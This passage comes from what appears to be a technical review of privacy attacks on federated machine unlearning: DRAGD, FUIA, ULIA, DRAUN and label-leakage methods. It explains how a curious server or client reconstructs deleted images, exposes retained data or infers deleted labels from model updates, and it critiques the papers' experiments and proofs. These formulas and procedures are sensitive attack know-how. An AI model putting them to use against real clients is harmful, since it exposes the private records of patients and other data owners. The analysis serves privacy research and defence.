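For CIFAR-10, Ju and colleagues used two larger networks, ConvNet64 and ResNet18, and compared DRAGD with the cosine-similarity attack of Geiping and colleagues. On ConvNet64, DRAGD raised SSIM from 0.105 to 0.265 and PSNR from 14.2 to 16.9 decibels. On ResNet18, it raised SSIM from 0.068 to 0.301 and PSNR from 10.4 to 13.3 decibels. These scores are still lower than those of the recognisable CIFAR-10 reconstructions in the earlier table, which averaged an SSIM of 0.64 and a PSNR of 21.1 decibels.

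Poor reconstructions in stage one explain at least part of the shortfall. The retained photographs reached an SSIM of only 0.305 on ConvNet64 and 0.265 on ResNet18. The server kept these poor copies fixed in stage two, so it subtracted the wrong gradient. On ResNet18, the deleted photographs had a higher SSIM than the retained ones used to recover them, but a lower PSNR.

Ju and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that more complex networks are more vulnerable. The reconstructions from the larger networks scored worse than the digits reconstructed from LeNet. They also tested no network on both kinds of image, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the data.

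There are no results for DRAGDP on CIFAR-10, so all the evidence for it comes from images that resemble one another. This is a significant gap because aeroplanes, frogs and trucks have much less in common than faces do, and a public photograph may be a poor starting point even when it has the right label.

### Freezing the retained images

The last experiment tested whether the server should hold the retained images fixed in stage two or let them change too. On MNIST, freezing them raised the SSIM of DRAGD from 0.713 to 0.975 and that of DRAGDP from 0.812 to 0.915. When the retained images could change, those in DRAGD first got worse and then only partly recovered. Ju and colleagues think that the search then relies too heavily on the old gradient and ends in a poor local minimum. That seems plausible, since the old gradient alone cannot distinguish retained images from deleted ones. But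 if the SSIM averages include the retained images, some of the gain may be an artefact, because freezing keeps those images near perfect.

This experiment also contradicts the main result. With frozen images, DRAGD beat DRAGDP on every score, even though public images are supposed to be the improvement. The same two attacks appear in three MNIST experiments, with very different results:

| MNIST experiment | DRAGD PSNR | DRAGD SSIM | DRAGDP PSNR | DRAGDP SSIM |
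|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 18.32 | 0.488 | 24.86 | 0.849 |
| Comparison of starting images | 19.87 | 0.631 | 26.50 | 0.899 |
| Retained images frozen | 29.62 | 0.975 | 23.39 | 0.915 |
| Retained images free to change | 14.42 | 0.713 | 16.24 | 0.812 |

Freezing is part of the standard attack, so the first three rows should describe the same procedure. Yet DRAGD's SSIM doubles between the first row and the third. Even the unfrozen version, at 0.713, scores higher than the standard attack in the first two experiments. The researchers may have used different numbers of images, which they report only for the main comparison, or the random start may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues showed that such attacks are very sensitive to the random seed, and Ju and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges. DRAGDP varies much less, from 0.849 to 0.915 when the images are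 frozen. The safest reading is that starting from public data makes the attack more reliable on digits, but it is unclear whether it also improves the best result.

### Chosen images instead of an unlearning run

The experiments simulate the deletion. Ju and colleagues computed a gradient on a chosen set of images, which they called the pre-unlearning gradient, then used the gradient on part of that set as the post-unlearning gradient. They describe a federation of ten clients, with the data spread unevenly among them, and training in batches of 64. But the gradients under attack come from small, hand-picked sets, and the paper describes no unlearning run between the two gradients.

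The paper does not state whether the experiments used different parameters for the two gradients. If the parameters were the same, subtracting the gradients would have given the exact gradient of the 12 deleted digits, and stage one would have been unnecessary. If they were different, the size of the change matters, and the paper doesn't report it. In either case, the paper doesn't compare the attack with inversion of the subtracted gradients. DLG was designed to invert a single gradient, so beating it on 16 images shows the value of having a second gradient. To show the value of reconstructing the retained images, the attack would have to beat inversion of the subtracted gradients at several distances between the old and new models.

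The researchers also state that they computed the gradients with FedAvg. Both objectives match a single gradient at known parameters, and neither stage simulates further local steps, so the objectives fit FedAvg only when the client takes one local step.

The high proportion of deleted images also favours the attack. Removing 12 of 16 images leaves only four for stage one, which are easy to reconstruct. Removing one would leave 15, and reconstructing 15 images at once is nearly the task at which DLG scored an SSIM of 0.218. The server would then freeze 15 bad copies and look for the last image in whatever remained. DRAGD is better suited to large deletions that leave few images. For a small deletion from a larger set, direct subtraction would probably work better, provided that the parameters had barely moved. Most real clients also have batches larger than 16, which makes stage one harder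 still.

Part of the paper also seems to be missing. The conclusion says the researchers proposed a defence called FedANI, which adds noise selectively to the sensitive parts of the gradient, and describes its protection as robust. The experimental setup lists FedANI's settings, including a gradient noise coefficient of 1 and a noise ratio of 0.005, and mentions a comparison with three other defences, which it does not name. But the paper never explains how FedANI chooses the sensitive parts, and it contains no results for it. Ju and colleagues posted this version on 13 July 2025 and have not replaced it. No separate account of FedANI seems to exist, so no published evidence supports its claimed protection.

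### The people who deleted nothing

The paper's clearest result is for the retained data, although the server's goal was to recover the deleted data. On LeNet, the server reconstructed the retained images almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 1.000 for digits and 0.963 for faces. If the client is a hospital and one group of patients asks for deletion, the retained images in R belong to the patients who did not ask.

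In this experiment, the deletion made the four retained digits easier to reconstruct. DLG could recover little from the gradient of all 16 digits, but it could recover the four that remained after 12 were deleted. Stage one uses only one gradient, so it would work equally well on any client that computes a gradient on four images, even without a deletion request. The underlying weakness is the small batch, and unlearning is one way a batch can become small.

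Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that deletion can expose retained data even when the attacker sees no gradients. They studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. They ran an existing attack on image classifiers before and after full retraining without the deleted data. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified 80.3% of the retained images as members before the deletion and 90.9% afterwards. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the share rose from 72.3% to 83.4%. These figures count only correct answers about retained images, so an attack that had become more likely to call any image a member would also score higher.

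Their own attack gives stronger evidence. It queries both versions of the model and sorts examples into retained, deleted and never seen, so it must also avoid false alarms. On TinyImageNet, it reached 94.3% for retained images on the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. In that test, the model's owner had used an exact unlearning method that splits the data among several models and retrains only those trained on the deleted examples. Using both versions improved the attack on retained data by up to 22.7% over the best attack on either version alone. The attack reveals much less than a reconstructed picture would, because the attacker must already have the image and learns only whether it was in the training set, but it requires only the models' predictions.

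Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that the problem can be far worse in principle. In their simplest example, five people submit the salaries 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a curator publishes the median, 40. The person earning 60 then withdraws. If the curator publishes the lower of the two middle values among the remaining four salaries, everyone learns that someone who did not withdraw earns 30.

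Publishing an exact median is never very private, so they also construct a task that a curator can answer once with little risk. Each record is a number from 1 to n, and the curator publishes approximately how many of these numbers occur with a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The private dataset contains each number at most once. The attacker has added many copies of every number, always a multiple of three, and now proceeds as follows:

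1. The attacker picks a group of numbers and deletes two copies of each. Their counts now leave remainder 1, or remainder 2 if the private dataset also contains the number.
2. The curator recomputes the answer, which is now approximately the number of private records in the chosen group.
3. The attacker deletes one more copy of each chosen number, which restores the multiple of three, and picks another group.

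After enough such answers, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the private records, unless the curator's answers are very inaccurate. This version requires on the order of n² planted records. A more elaborate task in the same paper needs only a handful, and that number may grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The curator correctly recomputes every answer from scratch on exactly the data that remains, so the attack works against exact unlearning.

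The task is artificial, and no one has shown that an ordinary image classifier leaks in this way. Unlike the attacker in DRAGD, who only watches the deletions, this one plants records and chooses when to delete them. Cohen and colleagues propose a definition of safe deletion that rules out such attacks. It requires that someone who sees the original model and then requests deletions learns nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records reveal.

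## Recovering images and labels from updates recorded over many rounds

DRAGD uses one gradient from before the deletion and one from after it. A FedAvg server instead receives changed parameters, possibly from the same client in dozens of rounds. In Zhou and Zhu's FUIA attack, the server keeps every update from training and unlearning. It condenses the updates of the client that requested the deletion into one vector for each period and subtracts one vector from the other. It then treats the result as the gradient of the deleted images and inverts it to recover them. For class unlearning, the server compares only the last layers of the old and new global models, and it recovers labels instead of images.

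### Turning the record into one gradient

Let wₜ be the global model that the server sends out in round t, and vₜ the parameters that the target client sends back. The client's update is uₜ = vₜ − wₜ. Zhou and Zhu weight each update by its share of all the changes that clients made in that round:

γₜ = ‖uₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ ‖uₜ,ᵢ‖₁, with i running over the clients in round t

Here ‖·‖₁ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The server adds up the weighted updates from the training rounds to get S, does the same for the unlearning rounds to get S′, and subtracts:

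S = Σₜ γₜuₜ (training),  S′ = Σₜ γₜuₜ (unlearning),  G = S − S′

In the last step, the server applies the inversion method of Geiping and colleagues to G, with the same cosine similarity and total-variation penalty, and computes the dummy gradient ∇L at the old global model. Cosine similarity suits G because it compares only directions, and G's length means little after so much weighting and adding. The formulas need a sign correction. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so uₜ and G point opposite to the gradients they stand for, and the server has to reverse the sign of G before the search.

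Zhou and Zhu call the weighting step "gradient separation" and describe it as removing the noise of other clients' data. Most of the separation happens earlier, when the server selects the target client's updates, which it receives individually. The other clients still affect uₜ through wₜ, which their data helped to train, and the weighting cannot remove that effect. It favours the rounds in which the target client changed the model most. Suppose four other clients each send an update of norm 1. If the target client's update also has norm 1, its weight is 1/5 and it adds a vector of norm 0.2 to the sum. If its update has norm 2, the weight is 1/3 and the vector has norm 0.67, more than three times as much.

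### What the subtraction leaves behind

The retained images cancel only if they contribute equally to S and S′, and nothing in the formulas ensures this. Suppose that in every round the retained images contribute R to the client's update and the deleted image contributes D. If the client takes part in ten training rounds and eight unlearning rounds, each time with a weight of 0.2, the difference is

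2(R + D) − 1.6R = 2D + 0.4R

With seven retained images, R could be up to seven times as long as D if all the gradients had similar lengths and directions, and the leftover 0.4R would be longer than the signal 2D. Gradients of different images usually partly cancel, so the real error should be smaller, but it tends to grow with the number of retained images.

Another error appears if the client averages its loss over its whole dataset. The exact subtraction multiplies the two mean gradients by n and n − m first, and FUIA has no such factors. For one deleted image and unchanged parameters, subtracting the means gives

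ḡ − ḡ′ = (1/n)·(∇ℓ − ḡ′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the deleted image. The server therefore gets the deleted gradient minus the average retained one. The error is small when the model already fits the retained images so well that ḡ′ is close to zero. It also mostly disappears if the client trains in many small batches, since the update then adds up batch averages and behaves more like a sum.

The model's parameters also change over the recorded rounds. Even a single FedAvg update only approximates a gradient, and according to *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026), the mismatch grows with the number of local steps. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) measures the mismatch as the cosine loss that remains when the dummy images are identical to the real ones. If that loss is not zero, a wrong image may have a lower loss than the right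 one. In FUIA, the mismatch extends over many rounds and two separate periods, because the attack compares the sum of all the updates with a gradient at a single point, the model at the end of the original training.

Other methods handle this better. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) follows SME in computing the dummy gradient at a model on the line between the start and end of local training, where the true gradient should be nearly parallel to the update. For several rounds, *AGIC* (2022) reconstructs images from each update separately, pairs up the similar ones and then reconstructs them jointly. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) compares each round's gradient with a dummy gradient at that round's parameters and averages the mismatches. The server in FUIA has the data to do this, since it knows every global model it sent out as well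 as the recorded updates. Adding the updates together first discards which model each one came from.

After exact retraining under FedSGD, the server might reconstruct the deleted data better from the first round alone than from many rounds. The difference between a client's first-round gradients in the original and retraining runs comes only from the deleted data, while every later round adds drift. But if the server independently picks half the clients for each round, a given client has only a one-in-four chance of being in the first round of both runs.

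### One deleted image

Zhou and Zhu tested FUIA with ten clients. In each round, five clients chosen at random each trained for three local rounds on their own data. The models were ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-44 for CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. Before federated training, Zhou and Zhu pretrained each model on 80% of the images and set aside the other 20% as the clients' private data.

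In the main experiment, each of the ten clients had eight images and deleted one, although splitting a fifth of CIFAR-10 among them would have given each at least 1,000. Together they fine-tuned the model on 80 images, after it had been pretrained on at least 40,000. The model's parameters probably changed very little, which suits an attack that ignores most of the change. Hu and colleagues had already found that longer fine-tuning made reconstructions worse in their centralised version of this setup.

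The client unlearned the image either by retraining or with UnrollingSGD, an approximate method that reverses the image's influence by adding or subtracting its gradient. FUIA produced recognisable images in both cases, with more detail after UnrollingSGD. As a baseline, Zhou and Zhu applied Hu and colleagues' attack to the difference between the two global models, but got only blurry, noisy images. This supports Zhou and Zhu's decision to work with one client's updates.

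Zhou and Zhu first attributed the weaker result after retraining to the randomness of a new training run. In a revised version of the paper, they instead wrote that retraining gives the attacker less precise gradient information. They also argue that retraining is rarely practical in federated learning, so the results for approximate methods matter more.

The two unlearning methods differed more when each client held 256 images and deleted one. After UnrollingSGD, the reconstructions were about as good as before. After retraining, only one of the four randomly chosen clients shown had a reasonably clear reconstruction. The larger dataset thus gave the deleted image some incidental protection, but only when unlearning was exact. Zhou and Zhu suggest that a client with more data learns more complex features, which blur the estimated gradient. A simpler explanation is that UnrollingSGD puts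 the deleted image's own gradient into the client's update, however many images the client keeps, whereas after retraining the server has to recover that gradient from a small difference between two sums, each dominated by the 255 retained images.

Deleting more images also weakened the attack. When each client deleted two images, the reconstructions kept the main features but lost detail. With four, they were blurrier still, and sometimes the features of one image were missing. Zhou and Zhu attribute this to the larger change in the model. Inversion is also harder with several images.

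They also repeated the attack on retraining under FedSGD, and the reconstructions were significantly better than under FedAvg. Each gradient is exact in this case, though their weighted sums still cover different rounds and models. The improvement shows that hidden local steps cost the attacker a good deal, even with only three local training rounds. (Zhou and Zhu also tested pruning and noise as defences, and both reduced the model's accuracy.)

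### Deleting a whole client

A client that deletes everything sends no updates during unlearning, so there is no S′ to subtract. The server uses the training sum S directly and adds a hint from the difference between the old global model w° and the unlearned one wᵘ:

minimise over x′:  −(1 − ρ)·cos(∇L, S) − ρ·cos(∇L, w° − wᵘ) + α·TV(x′)

Here cos is the cosine similarity and ∇L is again the dummy gradient at the old model. S and w° − wᵘ both need their signs reversed, for the same reason as G. ρ sets how much the server relies on the global difference, which also contains changes from the other clients. Zhou and Zhu tried values from 0 to 0.5 and got the best images at 0.1. Higher values let in too much noise. The images were also worse at 0, where the server ignores the unlearned model, so the deletion did reveal some information.

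At the best setting, nine tenths of the weight in the comparison goes to updates that the server had before anyone asked for deletion, so a curious server could run most of this attack on any client at any time. The deletion request only improves the quality of the reconstruction slightly and identifies which client has something it wants removed.

In the main test each client held one image, and FUIA reconstructed it after both retraining and FedEraser, the method that replays stored updates, with somewhat better results after FedEraser. One image per client is the easiest case for ordinary gradient inversion, so this success is weak evidence about real clients. When each client held eight images, the attack recovered only part of the deleted client's data, blurred, and the baseline recovered almost nothing. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that client unlearning is considerably harder to attack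 than sample unlearning.

Both image attacks therefore work best on very small datasets. Only the attack on UnrollingSGD still worked at 256 images, and a hospital or bank would hold far more. The experiments more closely resemble a phone with a handful of labelled photos.

### Finding a deleted class in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights and a bias for each class. With the usual classification loss, each training image pulls its class's row towards the image's features and pushes the other rows away. If unlearning removes every image of a class, nothing pulls on that class's row any more and it drifts, while the other rows lose only a weak push. The row that changed most therefore probably belongs to the deleted class.

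Zhou and Zhu turn this into a discrimination score. For each class i, let aᵢ be the sum of the absolute changes in its weights between the old and new global models, and cᵢ the absolute change in its bias. The score is

dᵢ = β·aᵢ/Σⱼaⱼ + (1 − β)·cᵢ/Σⱼcⱼ

with β = 0.5, so that weights and biases count equally. Suppose the weights of three classes change by 6, 2 and 2 in total, and their biases by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first class scores 0.5·0.6 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.55, and the others score 0.25 and 0.20. The server names the first class as deleted. If it knows that k classes are gone, it names the k highest.

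Zhou and Zhu trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, since the pretraining images would have included the deleted class. They tested the attack on both full retraining and FUCDP, an approximate method that removes the parts of the network most closely associated with the class. When one, two or three classes were deleted, the attack identified all of them in every trial. With four, it identified all four in 80% of trials and three of the four in the rest. Random guessing would identify all four about once in 210 attempts. The researchers suggest that a retained class closely related to a deleted one sometimes changes more than the deleted class does.

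This attack is much more reliable than the image attacks, but it may not tell the server anything new. In the paper's own algorithm, the server receives and carries out the request to unlearn a specific class, so it would already know which class was removed. The attack is more useful to someone who did not receive the request. Computing the score requires only two global models, which every client receives during normal training. For example, a bank could compare the two models to find out which type of fraud another bank no longer wanted in the model.

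### Labels when only some examples go

Labels are harder to recover when the client deletes a few examples and keeps others of the same class. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* presents ULIA, an attack for this case. It gives the example of a patient who asks several hospitals to remove their record from a shared model, where recovering the label would reveal the patient's diagnosis. The paper claims to be the first to reveal label leakage in federated unlearning, although FUIA had recovered the labels of deleted classes six months earlier.

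The server in ULIA has the old and new parameters of both the target client and the global model. It computes the change in each, Δ_local and Δ_global, and converts them into an estimated gradient difference:

(Δ_global − Δ_local) / ((1 − s)·η)

Here s is the client's share of all the training data, and η is an estimated learning rate, taken from the average ratio between the lengths of local and global changes in earlier rounds. For each label l, the server averages this difference over the corresponding part of the last layer to get Aₗ. It then calculates how far Aₗ lies from the mean of all labels, in standard deviations:

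Zₗ = (Aₗ − mean of A) / (standard deviation of A)

Any label with a score above 2 counts as deleted.

The derivation assumes that Δ_global equals s·Δ_local, which is true only if no other client's parameters changed. Under that assumption, the formula reduces to −Δ_local/η, which does not depend on the global model. The learning rate has no effect either, because multiplying every Aₗ by the same positive number leaves the Z-scores across labels unchanged. The Z-scores therefore depend only on the change in the last layer of the client's own model. In practice, other clients' parameters do change, and subtracting their combined effect may help or hurt.

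The experiments used ten clients, 100 rounds of training and ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested FedEraser, Rapid Retrain, which speeds up retraining with information about the curvature of the loss, and SGA-EWC, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the retained data. The success rate is the number of correctly predicted labels divided by the number of distinct labels in the true and predicted sets combined. If a client deletes three labels and the attack predicts two of them plus a wrong one, it scores 2/4. The table gives averages over 100 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the data was spread evenly across clients and the attacker knew how many labels to find. The bottom row gives the calculated rate for random guesses among ten labels.

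| Unlearning method | Share of client's data deleted | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Retrain | 10% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Rapid Retrain | 1% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| FedEraser | 10% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| FedEraser | 1% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| SGA-EWC | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| SGA-EWC | 1% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

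These scores are well above chance even when the client deletes only 1% of its data, which is too little for FUIA to recover a picture reliably after retraining. Labels are easier to recover than pictures because there are only ten of them. The attack was less accurate when the data was spread unevenly, as it is in most real federations. In that setting, with 10% of the client's data deleted, the CIFAR-10 scores for sample unlearning ranged from 0.585 to 0.835.

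When the attacker did not know the number of deleted labels, the reported success rates were only slightly lower. For FedEraser with 10% deleted, the rate for three labels fell from 0.80 to 0.747. But the printed rule cannot produce this result. The Z-scores of ten labels add up to zero, and their squares add up to ten. If two labels scored above the threshold of 2, their squares would add up to more than 8. The other eight scores would have to add up to less than −4, so their squares would add more than 2 and bring the total above ten. At most one label can therefore pass the threshold, so the success rate could not exceed 1/2 for two deleted labels or 1/3 for three. The researchers must have used a different rule or threshold in these tests, so the results for a known number of labels are safer to rely on.

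The perfect scores for client unlearning are also hard to interpret. When the data was spread evenly across clients, ULIA scored 1.000 whether the departing client's data had one, two or three labels. But a client with an even share of the data would hold all ten labels, and the paper does not explain how such a client could delete data with only one.

### Without the old model

FUIA and ULIA both compare two versions of a model. In a centralised setting, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a deleted class using only the unlearned model, since a company normally overwrites the old one. For each class, the attacker searches for an input that maximises the model's confidence in that class. The resulting images look like noise, but the model assigns a high probability to the target class if it was retained and a noticeably lower one if it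 was deleted.

Across four image datasets and five unlearning methods, including full retraining, an attacker with the model's parameters correctly classified 98.5% of classes as deleted or retained when one class had been deleted. With three deleted, the figure was 91.2% using the better of two selection rules. An attacker who could only query the model reached about 78% and 76%. Zheng and colleagues compare these numbers with a guessing rate of 50%, which is too low. Each dataset has ten classes, so an attacker who always answered "retained" would be right 90% of the time with one deleted class and 70% with three. The query-only attack does worse than this baseline for one class and only slightly better for three, while the attack with the model's parameters clearly beats it in both cases. In a test on house-number images after retraining, however, the success of the attack with the model's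 parameters dropped sharply once more than four classes had been deleted.

Federated clients receive the parameters of every global model, so they have the access the stronger attack requires. This includes clients that joined after the deletion and never received the old model.

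## Reconstruction when the server does not know how the client unlearned

DRAGD and FUIA compare what a client sent before the deletion with what it sent afterwards. In many unlearning methods, the server can skip this comparison because the client carries out the unlearning itself. The client receives the global model, changes its parameters to remove the influence of the deleted data, and sends the changed model back. The server only has to subtract the model it sent from the one it receives, so it needs no archive of old updates. If the client took a single step, there is also no drift to correct, because the client computed that step at parameters the server knows.

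The server may not know which unlearning rule the client used, and the same deleted image produces different changes under different rules. Lamri and colleagues designed DRAUN for this situation. Their 2025 version covers four datasets and four network architectures, and their 2026 revision covers five of each. The scores and proofs below come from the 2025 version.

### What the client sends back

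Let w be the parameters the client receives and w′ the parameters it returns. Let D be the gradient of the loss on the deleted data and R the average gradient on the retained data, both at w. Under the simplest rule, the client takes one step of gradient ascent on the deleted data, and the server sees

w′ − w = ηD

A client that follows this rule sends the server the gradient of exactly the data it wants to remove. If it unlearns one photo by plain ascent, the update contains only that photo's gradient, whereas in ordinary training the photo contributes a small part of the average over a batch, which had 128 images in the DRAUN experiments. In the three-point regression example, the deleted point's gradient was (−6, −15; −3), and dividing the first two entries by the third gives (2, 5) whatever the learning rate.

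Practical methods limit how far the ascent can go. In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022), a departing client raises the loss on all its data while keeping the parameters within a fixed distance of a reference model, the average of the other clients' models. The client computes this reference by removing its own last model v from the average over N clients, and starts the ascent there. The difference w′ − w therefore includes an extra term, (w − v)/(N − 1), which a server that kept v can subtract.

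Halimi and colleagues designed their method to avoid storing client updates, partly because stored updates can leak data. But the client still has to send the server the model it produces by gradient ascent. The server then passes this model unchanged to the remaining clients as their starting point, so a curious client could attack it too.

Other rules use the retained data in the same step. One comes from Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, who were not working on deletion requests or federated learning. They wanted to train a clean model on data that contained backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model assign any marked image to a class the attacker has chosen. Their method, ABL, sets aside the examples that the model learns suspiciously fast, then minimises the loss on the clean data minus the loss on the suspicious data. Lamri and colleagues apply the same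 formula to retained and deleted data. After one step, the server sees

w′ − w = η(D − R)

In the regression example, the two retained points have an average gradient of (−3.5, −1; −1.5), so D − R is (−2.5, −14; −1.5). Dividing the first two components by the third gives (1.67, 9.33) instead of (2, 5). Subtracting the two mean gradients directly gives the same wrong answer, but under the mixed rule a single message already contains the error.

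Ordinary gradient inversion has the same problem with images. It searches for an image whose gradient matches D − R, but the deleted image's gradient is D. As with FUIA, the error shrinks when the model fits the retained data well. However, the model probably learned the deleted image too, so D may also be small.

### Searching under two rules at once

DRAUN adds dummy retained images to the search and tests both kinds of rule. The server starts with random dummy images for the deleted data and an equal number for the retained data. It then repeats these steps:

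1. It feeds the dummy images through the global model and computes their gradients, D̃ and R̃.
2. It simulates an ascent update from D̃ alone and a mixed update from D̃ − R̃.
3. It measures how far each simulated update is from the one the client sent, and keeps the better match.
4. It adjusts the dummy images to improve that match, with a small total-variation penalty for roughness.

The experiments used between 6,000 and 24,000 repetitions. The server can switch between rules during the search, so it does not have to decide in advance which one the client followed. A good match does not prove that the server chose the right rule, because the mixed rule gives nearly the same update as plain ascent when the dummy retained images have almost no gradient.

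DRAGD also creates dummy retained images, but needs them to be accurate. DRAUN's dummies only have to account for the part of the update that the deleted images cannot, and Lamri and colleagues state that the method is not meant to recover the true retained images. When one image is deleted, a single dummy has to represent all the retained data the client used.

### Scores on one deleted image

Lamri and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The clients trained an eight-layer convolutional network for 100 rounds, by which time its accuracy had stopped improving. One client then unlearned some of its data, in most tests one image in one step. The baseline was the attack by Hu and colleagues, which inverts the change in parameters directly and does not account for retained data.

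The DRAUN team tested four gradient-based unlearning methods. Two of them, by Halimi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, compute the update from the deleted data alone. ABL mixes deleted and retained data, as does a backdoor-removal method that Alam and two other team members published in 2024. The table gives averages over ten CIFAR-10 images.

| Unlearning method | Mixes in retained data | Hu SSIM | DRAUN SSIM | Hu PSNR | DRAUN PSNR |
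|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | no | 0.870 | 0.850 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| Halimi and colleagues | no | 0.849 | 0.837 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| ABL | yes | 0.004 | 0.641 | 5.5 | 21.1 |
| Alam and colleagues | yes | −0.006 | 0.611 | 5.4 | 20.9 |

The older attack is slightly better when the client uses only deleted data. It had the higher SSIM in six of the eight such comparisons across all four datasets. DRAUN's extra dummies make little difference here, so a server that does not know the rule loses almost nothing by using DRAUN.

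On the mixed rules, DRAUN did far better than the older attack on every dataset. With ABL, its SSIM was 0.648 on CIFAR-100, 0.760 on MNIST and 0.993 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters sorted by writer. The older attack scored close to zero on all three. DRAUN's CIFAR-10 results were still clearly worse than under plain ascent, so mixing in retained data gives the deleted image some protection.

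Retained data may not fully explain why the older attack failed so badly. On MNIST with ABL, the attack averaged 2.0 decibels, while a completely black picture would score roughly 9.5 because most of an MNIST image is black. Lamri and colleagues report that the search got stuck at a high loss, and their theory contains an error that could produce this result.

### The proof that ordinary inversion fails

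Lamri and colleagues support the experiments with Theorem 1, which states that the deleted image is not a local minimum of the ordinary inversion objective when a client uses the mixed rule. The search should therefore move away from the correct image even if it starts there.

The proof uses a matrix J with one row for each model parameter and one column for each pixel. Its entries give the rate at which the dummy image's gradient changes as a pixel changes. The client's loss is the retained loss minus the deleted loss, so its gradient is R − D. The attacker compares this with the gradient of an ordinary loss on the dummy image. At the true image, the dummy gradient is D, which leaves a mismatch of R − 2D. The slope of the search objective at that point is

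−2Jᵀ(R − 2D)

If this slope is not zero, the true image cannot be a minimum. Lamri and colleagues assume that J has full column rank and conclude that the slope is non-zero because R − 2D is non-zero.

But full column rank only guarantees that J times a non-zero change in pixels is non-zero, and Jᵀ times a non-zero vector can still be zero. Models usually have more parameters than an image has pixels, so some non-zero vectors are perpendicular to every column of J, and Jᵀ turns each of these into zero. The theorem also needs the condition that the mismatch is not one of these vectors.

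A small regression model gives a counterexample. It predicts ŷ = wx + b, with w and b both zero. The deleted example has input 1 and the retained example has input 2, and both have target 1. An example with input x then has the gradient (−x; −1), so D is (−1; −1), R is (−2; −1), and J is the column (−1; 0), which has full rank. The mismatch R − 2D is (0; 1), which is not zero, but Jᵀ times it is. The server compares R − D, which is (−1; 0), with the dummy gradient, and the squared distance is

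(x − 1)² + 1

This is smallest at x = 1, the deleted input. All the theorem's assumptions hold, but ordinary inversion finds the right answer.

The example disproves Theorem 1 as a universal statement but depends on a coincidence. With a real image, the mismatch would have to be perpendicular to hundreds or thousands of columns at once, which is very unlikely, so the theorem's conclusion will hold in nearly every practical case. Even then, the theorem shows only that the minimum is not exactly at the deleted image. A minimum a tiny distance away would still give the attacker an almost perfect copy.

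#### A sign that changes the result

The 2D in the mismatch arises partly because the proof gives the attacker's dummy loss a plus sign, while the client's loss has a minus sign in front of the deleted data. An attacker who knows that the client is unlearning would use a minus sign too. The two deleted gradients would then cancel at the true image, leaving a mismatch of R, the retained data's contribution. With the sign used in Theorem 1, the mismatch would be −2D even if the retained gradient were zero, so the theorem cannot show that the retained data causes the failure.

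Lamri and colleagues also give a lower bound on the reconstruction error, and its proof uses R as the mismatch, which contradicts the R − 2D in Theorem 1. Correcting the sign makes a simple bound possible. If the slope of the search objective changes by at most K when the image changes by one unit, every local minimum is at least

2‖JᵀR‖ / K

away from the deleted image. This bound expresses what Theorem 1 was meant to show. Retained data pushes the search away from the deleted image, and the guaranteed error shrinks to zero as the model fits the retained data better. It still requires JᵀR to be non-zero. In the regression example, a retained input of 0 instead of 2 makes JᵀR zero, and inversion with the corrected sign again finds the deleted input.

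The sign also matters for the experiments. In a typical classifier, an image's gradient is negative for the bias of its own class and positive for the biases of all the others. If an attacker reverses the sign of the observed update but keeps the correct label, no image can produce the required pattern. The search would get stuck at a high loss, as the older attack did on ABL and on the method by Alam and colleagues. This does not prove that the older attack used the wrong sign, since a reconstruction that never improves on random noise would score just as badly. But running that attack with both signs would show how much of the gap between 0.004 and 0.641 comes from DRAUN's treatment of retained data.

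The 2026 version repeats the claim that theory explains why the earlier attacks fail. The experiments are better evidence for this than the 2025 proof.

#### What the theory promises for DRAUN

Another theorem states that the true deleted and retained images are a local minimum of DRAUN's objective. This is correct because the mismatch between the simulated and real updates is zero at that point and cannot be negative. However, other pairs of images may match equally well. In the regression example, every pair in which the retained input is larger than the deleted input by 1 produces the same update, so a server that searches for both could return 5 and 6 as easily as 1 and 2.

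To rule out such ties near the true pair, the proof assumes that the deleted and retained images each have a full-rank matrix J. This is not enough, because the columns of the two matrices must also be independent of each other, and in the example they are identical.

Lamri and colleagues also derive an upper bound on DRAUN's error, but they assume that the dummy retained images get closer to the true ones as the search continues. This is a strong assumption for an attack that doesn't try to recover those images. Their analysis does help explain why the search starts better when the dummy deleted and dummy retained images are different. If two of them are nearly identical and have the same label, their gradients almost cancel in the mixed rule, and the simulated update nearly disappears.

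### More images, more steps and larger networks

Batches remain difficult for DRAUN. When the client used ABL to delete two or four FEMNIST characters at once, the reconstructions were still accurate. On CIFAR-100, they became noisier as the batch grew from two to four, though they kept some of the original shapes. When Lamri and colleagues increased the number of deleted images up to 128, reconstruction quality fell on all four datasets, both for the rules without retained data and for the mixed ones.

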